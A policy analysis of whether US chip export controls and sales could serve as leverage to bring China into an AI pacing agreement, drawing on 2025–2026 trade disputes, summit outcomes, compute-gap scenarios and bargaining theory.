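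Amodei told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China from his company, Anthropic, argues that a close race between the two countries puts pressure on companies to release models without proper safety work and makes governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic therefore thinks talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States is far ahead.

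Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang favors selling China more chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 Rhodium Group analysis by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, summarizes his argument that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. He also plays down the use of AI to build better AI as a normal step in the technology's development, so he has less reason to want a pacing agreement.

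Huang's argument has a gap if the aim is an AI agreement, because China's dependence on Nvidia gives Washington leverage only if Washington is prepared to stop sales. Promising never to stop them would make it safe for China to depend on Nvidia, but would give up that leverage. Without such a promise, Beijing has a reason to limit its purchases, as it did with the H20 and H200. A Chinese cloud computing executive quoted by Anthropic said American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference to Chinese AI, but dismissed the concern that importing them would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

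Beijing regards both the controls and Amodei's plan as hostile. China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state newspaper Global Times gathered three researchers to respond. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That is a fair warning about motives, and it applies equally to Huang, whose company would profit from the sales he recommends.

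| Position | Offer to China | Threat to China | Would Washington lift controls in return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | A slowdown that binds the United States too | Less compute if it refuses | It would have to hold back the threatened restrictions while China complied |
| Amodei | Dialogue and cooperation on safety | None that depends on China's answer | No |
| Huang | Nvidia's chips, for money | None | It would relax them without asking for an agreement |
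| Beijing | Sees none in Amodei's plan | Sees the existing controls as containment | It objects to the controls, but has also limited purchases of permitted chips |

### Why a permanent control is not an offer

Chip supply can affect China's decision about an agreement only if the supply depends on that decision. Suppose that, on some scale, China values slowing its own AI development at −10, an American slowdown at +6, the lifting of current controls at +5, and new restrictions at −5.

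| American policy | Result for China if it signs | Result for China if it refuses | China's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the controls either way | −4 | 0 | Refuse |
| Lift the controls if China signs | 1 | 0 | Sign |
| Keep the controls, and add restrictions if China refuses | −4 | −5 | Sign |
| Add restrictions either way | −9 | −5 | Refuse |

If Washington's policy is the same whether or not China signs, China's payoff is always 4 lower from signing than from refusing. Amodei's plan has this problem as a bargain because China would still face the controls after agreeing to everything he asks, so it would need some other reason to agree.

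A permanent control can still slow China's AI development, whether or not China signs anything. It can also strengthen a threat of further restrictions, because a country with few spare chips loses more when its remaining supply stops. And falling far behind might make China value an American slowdown more. If that value rose from 6 to 11 in the example, China would gain by signing even with the controls in place. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's view that talks work better from a large lead. But a large lead also makes a shared speed limit look more like permanent second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

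Either an offer of chips or a threat could get China to sign an agreement. Signing in exchange for chips would leave China better off than before the talks, while signing under threat would leave it worse off and give it a reason to withdraw as soon as its own factories weakened the threat.

Offering to lift controls has problems too, because extra chips would be fairly safe to supply only if inspectors could reliably tell what Chinese developers were training. Otherwise, Washington would be equipping a country that might be cheating. Renting out compute would be less risky, because the owner can cut off access. Goujon and Reynolds describe a possible policy of channeling Chinese demand through large American cloud companies. They discuss it as part of a broader deal-making approach to China, but it could also reward China for accepting limits on AI.

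How much China would concede for chips is uncertain because its companies and its government want different things. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that he has also said Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. But the government, which would sign the agreement, has other priorities. WPLG's *The Latest* (2026) reports that President Xi went to Washington in September seeking an end to American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing may value a concession on those sales more than any number of chips.

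Some Chinese officials and advisers may also distrust an arms-control bargain with a stronger rival. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took over ten years after the 1962 Cuban crisis to develop ways to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

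### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China can respond to threats over chips by threatening to restrict rare earth exports. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The following month, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. The United States retaliated partly by restricting sales of chip design software to China in late May. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the two governments agreed to resume rare earth shipments. This shows that chip controls can be traded, although the United States traded this one for rare earths rather than limits on AI.

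A larger confrontation followed in the autumn. On September 29 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. This "affiliates rule" closed a loophole that had let listed companies buy through their subsidiaries. On October 9 Beijing announced rare-earth controls that would apply outside China. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The American *de minimis* rule uses the same method for American content. President Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

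The two presidents agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls it a "freeze-for-freeze" agreement that preserved the status quo without a structural breakthrough.

| | What it suspended | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The affiliates rule | Its main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
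| China | The rare-earth controls announced in October | The licence requirement from April |

China used its leverage well. Washington suspended a rule that would have made its chip controls much harder to evade, and in return got mostly continued access to supplies it already had. But Beijing did not get the central chip controls removed, which suggests that neither government thought it could win a longer fight without unacceptable harm to itself.

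Cutting off rare earths also does damage faster than cutting off chips. A car plant can run out of magnets within weeks, while a country that stops receiving AI chips keeps the ones it has. If Washington threatened to throttle China's compute and Beijing responded by restricting rare earths, American factories might be in trouble long before Chinese AI developers were. Goldstein and Salib's threat would be believable only if the American government were willing to accept that damage or had already found other suppliers. Japan's experience after 2010 suggests that finding enough suppliers can take more than a decade.

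American policy seems to have changed as a result. The opinion article *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was reshaping the controls. It criticized the approval of H200 sales for giving China access to important chips for little in return, even though China did not want the chips. A year later, Goujon and Reynolds expected concern about retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to either strict controls or deal-making.

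Fear of retaliation did not stop Washington from publishing its rule on remote access in November 2026, though, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Beijing still went ahead with the summit, so it evidently doesn't treat every new control as a reason to break off relations. It may still respond later. The two governments extended their truce, which was due to expire in November 2026, only to January 10, 2027.

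### What the two governments have agreed about AI

The earliest notable commitment dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. An essay in China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), starts from this modest accord to argue that cooperation on AI can succeed where cooperation on trade could not. Washington still tightened its chip controls the month after the accord.

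Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Before their May summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders should discuss the risks of AI weaponization and "runaway AI." But according to an opinion column in The Washington Times, the most prominent result was an order for 200 Boeing jets.

The two governments went further on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, when they set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",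 Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese state news agency's report on the same agreement, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), still calls it artificial intelligence.

Both sides spoke well of the results. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Amodei also welcomed the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

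Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than the Lima accord, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it limits only military use of AI, so developers can still build more powerful models as fast as they like. It would also be very hard for either government to check that the other was complying.

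| Meeting | Agreement on AI | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Tightened the next month |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | No relaxation announced as part of the AI agreement |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Tightened the same week |

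There is no public evidence that Washington traded chip controls for any of these commitments. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology. Four days after the meeting, Washington added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, including one under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. However, Washington has exchanged chip access for other things. It took a share of Nvidia's revenue in exchange for access to the H20, and Trump had first wanted that share to be 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman.

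This record is some evidence against the claim that chip controls make cooperation on AI impossible. While the controls were in force, the governments agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. But these steps require little sacrifice and help both sides, so neither needed anything in return. A pacing agreement would require China to give up something it values highly, and it may refuse to do that for a government that is restricting its access to chips.

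American reluctance is at least as large an obstacle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. As long as Washington doesn't want a binding agreement, it has no reason to use its leverage to get China to sign one.

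### Slowing down without China

Some critics of the controls argue that the United States doesn't need an agreement with China because its lead is large enough for it to slow down alone. They also argue that the controls destroy the trust that a joint slowdown would require.

The size of the lead sets a limit on this. Suppose China is *L* months behind and continues at the normal American pace while the United States slows down. Each month of American delay uses up one month of the lead, so the United States gains *L* extra months before China draws level, however sharply it slows. If controls hold China back as well, the United States gains more:

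extra time = L × (1 − v) ÷ (c − v)

Here *v* is the reduced American pace and *c* is China's pace, both as fractions of the normal American pace, and *c* is larger than *v*. The table assumes that *v* is one half.

| American lead at the start | Extra time if China keeps the normal pace | Extra time if China is held to three-quarters of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
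| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months |

In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" and noted that such estimates are uncertain. Amodei suggests that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six months is only a quarter to a half of that. Anthropic also thinks stronger controls and better protection against copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is about as much time as Amodei wants to gain, so the controls would then serve the purpose of an agreement. As Goujon and Reynolds summarize the argument, the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China is slowed at the same time.

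The calculation treats each country's pace as independent of the other's, which it may not be. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, a slower United States would also slow China, and the extra time would be longer than the table shows. But AI now does part of the work of building better AI, so a country that kept going at full speed might accelerate, and the American lead would then disappear sooner.

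A unilateral slowdown would also leave the two countries level, which Anthropic considers the most dangerous situation. A short one could still be useful as a first move because it would show that Washington accepts limits on its own companies, which would partly answer Xiang's complaint. The United States could also begin with measures that would delay it only slightly. Anthropic has already started bringing outside evaluators into the company without waiting for its competitors or China.

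### Whether trade helps or gets in the way

Huang sees trade as a source of American influence, but commercial ties could also make an agreement harder to reach. Once companies depend on sales to China, they have a reason to oppose any condition that might interrupt those sales. The American government has a similar reason, because it takes a share of the revenue under the H20 and H200 arrangements and would lose money by stopping the sales.

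Some industry pressure is against selling, though. The Washington Times column, which is sympathetic to Nvidia's sales, complains that American AI companies are "furiously lobbying" to keep American chips out of Chinese data centers. The chip trade with China is also small for now because Beijing has allowed few purchases. The economic ties most likely to restrain Washington are therefore in other industries, especially those that need rare earths or sell to Chinese buyers.

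Trade may also build the trust that a later agreement would need. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said the two sides might start with something relatively easy, such as farm goods, before moving on to AI and chips. He said early results "can also build more mutual trust" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The events of 2026 partly fit his view. The two governments set up a trade board and planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and they also opened an incident channel, but they made no progress on chips.

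Trade probably helps two governments agree on easy measures, such as opening a hotline, but makes more demanding agreements harder, because each government has more to lose by threatening to cut off a supplier or a customer. If Washington ever wants to sell China chips in return for limits on AI, it would do better to set the terms before large sales begin. When it tried to add new conditions to existing nuclear agreements after 1978, its trading partners, most of them allies, were reluctant even to reopen the agreements.

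## Whether to use the leverage now or hold it

A supplier that offers chips in exchange for treaty membership has to decide when to make the offer. Buyers have few alternatives today, but the treaty's terms and inspections are not ready. By the time they are, China may be able to supply itself and others. Nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine the best time, but a small model can show which of them matter most.

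### How long the window stays open

Let *v* be the yearly value to a state of full chip supply, *q* the share of that value it could get elsewhere (its outside option), and *c* the yearly cost of the treaty's obligations. Joining gives the state the value it cannot get elsewhere, so it joins if

v(1 − q) ≥ c

Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 100, *c* is 40 and *q* starts at 0.2. Membership then brings chips worth 80 for obligations that cost 40. If *q* rises by 0.1 a year, it reaches 0.6 after four years, and from then on the state would refuse membership. If pressure from the supplier makes the state develop substitutes twice as fast, it would refuse after only two years. The controls on chipmaking tools seem to have sped up substitution in China, though it is not known by how much.

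A state that has already joined may stay longer. If leaving would cost it 25 a year in sanctions and lost trade, it stays as long as v(1 − q) + 25 ≥ c, which holds until q reaches 0.85.

| | Value of *q* | Without added pressure | With added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state stops being willing to join | 0.6 | 4 years | 2 years |
| A member leaves | 0.85 | 6.5 years | 3.25 years |

Heavy penalties for leaving can deter states from joining as well as from leaving, because a state that looks ahead will consider the exit cost before it signs. In an example with payoffs counted once a year for ten years and no added pressure, a state that can leave for free gains 100 in total by joining and then leaving once the chips are no longer worth the obligations. If leaving costs 25 a year, the state gains 70 over seven years of membership and loses 75 over three years outside, so it does better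 never to join. With an exit cost of 10, it would still gain 50 in total, but it would leave sooner.

### When demand for compute grows

If *v* doubles to 200 and *c* stays at 40, the state is willing to join until *q* reaches 0.8. The window then lasts six years instead of four or, under pressure, three years instead of two.

The supplier's leverage, *v*(1 − *q*), can grow even while substitutes improve. In the next table, *v* doubles every four years and *q* still rises by 0.1 a year.

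| Year | *v* | *q* | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 2 | 141 | 0.4 | 85 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.6 | 80 |
| 6 | 283 | 0.8 | 57 |
| 8 | 400 | 1.0 | 0 |

After four years, the substitutes' share of the value has tripled, but the supplier has as much leverage as at the start. Leverage grows when the yearly percentage growth in *v* exceeds the yearly rise in *q* divided by (1 − q). This requires *v* to grow by more than 12.5% a year at the start and more than 25% once *q* reaches 0.6, so rising demand can postpone the decline in leverage but not prevent it.

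The obligations may also become more burdensome. The state's threshold for joining is q = 1 − c/v, so if the burden *c* doubles along with *v*, the threshold stays at 0.6 and the supplier gains no time. Hosting inspectors is about equally burdensome however valuable AI becomes, but a ban on training larger models becomes more burdensome as those models become more useful. Growing demand for compute therefore helps an agreement based on inspections more than one based on prohibitions.

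The supplier also has to give up more to offer chips when they are scarce. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, that during a shortage every chip sold to China is one that American organizations cannot use. Washington may therefore be least willing to offer chips when the offer would be most persuasive.

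### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis provides estimates for China to compare with the model. It projects the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and channels Chinese demand for rented compute through the largest American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Each scenario has one version with slow growth in Chinese chip production and one with fast growth.

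| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap from six-fold to twelve-fold because so much of China's compute comes from foreign suppliers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the compute China accesses remotely at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire 2026 output at the equivalent of about 880,000. Smuggling adds more. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which is enough power for roughly a million H100s, including servers and cooling.

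We can compare these gaps with the model if we assume that full supply would bring China level with the United States and that the value of compute is proportional to its amount. Under strict enforcement, *q* would then be about 0.08 in 2027. By 2030 it would be 0.06 with slow Chinese growth and 0.2 with fast growth. Even in the fast case, *q* would rise by only 0.04 a year, and at that pace it would not reach 0.6 until about 2040. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030, which also suggests a slow rise.

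However, the date depends heavily on how value is assumed to grow with compute. A country uses its first chips for its most important work, so a fifth of the compute may give it much more than a fifth of the benefit. If value grows with the square root of compute, *q* is 0.29 in 2027 and reaches 0.45 by 2030 in the fast case. It would then pass 0.6 in about 2033. The evidence supports a window longer than four years for China, but not a precise length.

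The scenarios also limit the force of the objection that pressure speeds up the loss of control. If strict enforcement made Chinese production grow fast and a transactional policy kept growth slow, the gap in 2030 would be five-fold under both policies. The faster growth would cancel the advantage of strict enforcement but would not make it worse than a transactional policy, at least until 2030.

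But Washington would have less left to withhold. After strict enforcement and fast growth, China would control nearly all of its compute. With a transactional policy and slow growth, China would have about 20% as much compute as the United States. Based on the strict scenario with slow growth, it could supply only about 6% of the US level by itself, so the other 14 percentage points, or 70% of its total, would depend on American policy. Washington could cut off the rented part at once, but not the H200s already delivered. This is the best argument for selling compute to China as a source of leverage, and it works only if Beijing lets its companies become that dependent.

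Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two scenarios, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. In the model, *q* would then rise at the faster rate, and the supplier would get neither a larger lead nor an agreement.

### Why a state that is gaining strength may wait or leave

In the model, the state decides afresh each year, but a government can also plan ahead, and the other side knows it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines the problem this creates to explain why states fight when both would do better with a settlement. A state that expects to become stronger can promise to be restrained later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong. A declining rival may then attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects to be attacked. This commitment problem arises even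 when each side knows exactly what the other wants.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows when such bargains fail. The state that is weaker today must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by fighting now. If it can't provide all of that at once, it has to promise the rest for later. But once it is stronger, it will keep only the promises it still prefers to a fight, so its rival discounts the others. The bargain breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by avoiding the fight, while slower shifts leave room for a deal.

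China is the state gaining strength in chips. In the ten-year example without an exit cost, it would sign and then leave after about four years, so the other members should expect only about four years of restraint from it. That could be enough for a pacing agreement meant to gain time for safety research, but it would not be enough for a permanent ban.

China might also prefer to wait for better terms, especially if the early ones are harsh. The supplier can ask for at most v(1 − q), which falls from 80 today to 50 in three years. If the supplier demands 70 now, China gains only 10 in the first year by accepting and nothing in the second, so it loses very little by holding out. If the supplier demands 40, holding out means giving up 40 in the first year alone.

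One remedy Fearon suggests is for the rising state to limit the sources of its own strength. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do this by restricting chip research and chipmaking equipment, but China would be giving up what improves its bargaining position.

Bargaining is also harder when the thing traded is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Chips also strengthen the state that receives them, and chipmaking machines strengthen it for longer. Powell finds that such bargains can survive if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. That is another reason to deliver chips in batches and be more careful with machines.

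Washington has trouble making believable promises too. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that each of its reversals on chip exports taught Chinese planners that American supply could disappear again for political reasons. If the state in the model thinks there is a probability *s* that the supplier will keep its word, it joins only if

s × v(1 − q) ≥ c

The window shrinks from four years to three if *s* is 0.8, and at 0.5 the state is barely willing to join even today. A supplier can therefore lose its leverage by being unreliable, even if its rival produces no chips.

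American promises of restraint in AI itself could be just as hard to believe. If strict controls gave the United States a very large lead, China would become the declining side in AI capability even as its chip industry improved. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the AI race and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Building the largest possible lead before negotiating could therefore make American assurances less credible.

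### Why rivals concede less than friends

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) compares two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national income, but Iraq would not give up any Kuwaiti territory. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a much smaller loss. After an election, a new Israeli government agreed to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories.

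Drezner attributes the difference to how much future conflict each side expects. A state that gives in to a rival loses what it concedes and enters the next dispute in a weaker position, with a reputation for yielding. It worries less about the next dispute when it gives in to an ally. Rivals therefore threaten each other more often but win smaller concessions. When sanctions would hurt the target far more than the sender, Drezner predicts significant concessions from an ally and only moderate ones from an adversary. His statistical tests in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) strongly support this pattern.

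In the model, expected conflict raises *c*. If the fear of looking weak adds 20 to the cost of the same obligations, the state refuses once *q* reaches 0.4. The window is then two years, or one under pressure. Better relations would lengthen the window as much as a large delay to Chinese factories would. This may not fully apply to an offer of chips, because Drezner's evidence comes from sanctions, and a state that accepts an offer gets something to show its public.

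### Acting now

The case for an early offer depends mainly on how fast *q* rises. If the outside option improves by 0.2 a year, a delay of two years closes the window. If it improves by 0.04 a year, the same delay makes very little difference.

The essay in China Focus makes a broader argument for urgency, using three conditions for economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the sender does, have no other source at a similar price, and face a demand small enough to accept. The second condition corresponds to a low *q* and the third to a low *c*. The essay argues that recent American trade measures against China met none of these conditions, but that AI rules could still work because only about two dozen organizations in the two countries develop the most advanced models. That number will grow as capable models spread, even if China's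 chip industry does not advance.

Western leverage over third countries may run out sooner than leverage over China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models. A country that wants to use AI rather than develop it could combine a Chinese model with a modest number of chips, so its *q* may already be higher than China's. It has little reason to accept strict terms in exchange for more chips than it needs. This is a reason to approach such countries first, while Huawei still has few chips to export.

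An early offer would have to rely on obligations that suppliers can already check, such as registering chips and reporting who uses them. These would place little burden on members, but they would not stop a government from secretly training a forbidden model. Since trading partners tend to resist reopening an agreement, the first contracts would need a clause requiring stricter inspections once the technology for them works.

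### Waiting for terms and verification

Waiting makes sense if the window will stay open longer than the preparations take. In the model, three years of preparation fit into a four-year window but not a two-year one.

Much preparation remains. According to Fist and colleagues, no technology for verifying how AI chips are used is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on it. They propose a joint government-industry body to fund prototypes and build a fully verifiable data center. The body would also run contests in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching cheaters.

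They would use the time to strengthen the American position. They estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, although the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in production. The advantage in access is smaller because of H200 sales, smuggling, rented compute and foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese companies through intermediaries. They think tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise it to well over 100-fold. That is far above the 17-fold maximum in Rhodium Group's scenarios, perhaps partly because Rhodium counts everything already installed. The lower figure is safer for planning, since controls cannot remove chips that China already has.

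If *q* rises as slowly as in the scenarios, Washington could wait two or three years and still have most of its leverage over China. The more serious risk is that dangerous AI arrives before then. Rhodium Group writes that AI systems cannot yet build their successors without human help but may soon be able to. If that ability gives the leading country a decisive advantage, an agreement in 2030 could come too late, even if China still makes few chips. If the effects build up gradually, there is more time to get the inspections right. The timing therefore depends at least as much on how fast AI advances as on how fast Chinese chipmaking does.

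The same event would probably change every quantity in the model at once. Compute and the AI development that a treaty forbids would both become much more valuable, and neither government might be willing to sell compute or stop development. A supplier that waits until its leverage is greatest could find that nobody wants to trade.

### Threatening without cutting supply

A supplier could also keep selling and threaten to stop if the buyer refuses the treaty or breaks it. Whether this is better than a cut-off depends on how much the threat and the cut-off would each speed up *q*. If a threat raises the yearly increase in *q* from 0.1 to 0.12, the window lasts about 3.3 years, compared with two years if a cut-off doubles the increase to 0.2.

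Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that threats of sanctions work better than the record of imposed sanctions suggests. A state that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has an incentive to concede before they start, so sanctions are mostly imposed on states that have decided to resist. His data on disputes over economic and regulatory goals strongly support this. Asking Malaysia to inspect its data centers resembles those disputes, but the finding is weaker evidence about China, which would be asked to limit a technology it considers vital to its security.

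Threats to cut off supply are better suited to countries that already buy chips freely, because they have a supply to lose. Washington has already cut off most of what it could threaten to withhold from China. Goldstein and Salib's throttling proposal would have to rely on what China can still get, chiefly rented compute, H200s and chipmaking equipment. A transactional policy would give Washington more to threaten with.

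A threat also works only if the buyer believes that supply will continue when it complies, which Washington's reversals make harder to believe.

### What could hold members after the leverage has gone

Once *q* reaches 1, chips give a state no reason to stay. Let *b* be the yearly value of everything else that membership provides, and *e* the yearly cost of having left. A member then stays only if

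b + e ≥ c

With obligations of 40 and an exit cost of 25, the other benefits must be worth at least 15 to keep a state in the agreement. Over ten years, the state that would have lost 5 by joining gains 110 instead and has no reason to leave. Unlike penalties, benefits make states more willing to join as well as to stay.

Shared benefits last only if members can't easily get them elsewhere. Access to American models would lose value as Chinese models improved, just as access to American chips would lose value as Chinese chips improved. Money does not have this weakness, and neither do safety methods that members develop together and share only with each other.

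Installed monitoring makes staying in the agreement less burdensome. Suppose 10 of the 40 is the yearly equivalent of setting up inspections, which a member no longer bears once the cameras and meters are in place. The other benefits then need to be worth only 5. Monitoring can't stop a government that is willing to leave openly, but it makes leaving harder to hide, because a government that expels inspectors alerts the other members before it has trained anything.

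Making exit costly works best when most trade takes place among members, as in Barrett's model of the ozone treaty. Heavy exit penalties can deter states from joining, so a treaty could start with light ones and increase them as more countries join and the other benefits grow.

A shared interest in safety could outlast any supplier's advantage in chips. Fist and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread widely as training becomes more efficient, perhaps by a factor of ten or more each year, so that Chinese companies eventually face the same risks as American ones. Both countries would then have reason to cooperate. China Focus argues similarly that shared vulnerability would make a channel for reporting AI incidents self-enforcing. But slowing development would require a large sacrifice, unlike running a hotline. Governments may also become less worried about the danger if an agreement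 works and no disaster occurs.

This interest gives large members a stronger reason to stay than it gives small ones. If the United States or China left, the agreement would probably collapse, and the country that left would lose the other's restraint. A small state could leave and still benefit from everyone else's restraint, so other members would need to use chips, money or penalties to keep it in. How well it could do outside the agreement depends largely on China. As long as China belongs to the agreement and refuses to supply non-members, small states have nowhere else to buy advanced chips in quantity. If China leaves with a mature chip industry, small states gain another supplier just as the agreement loses one of its two most important members.
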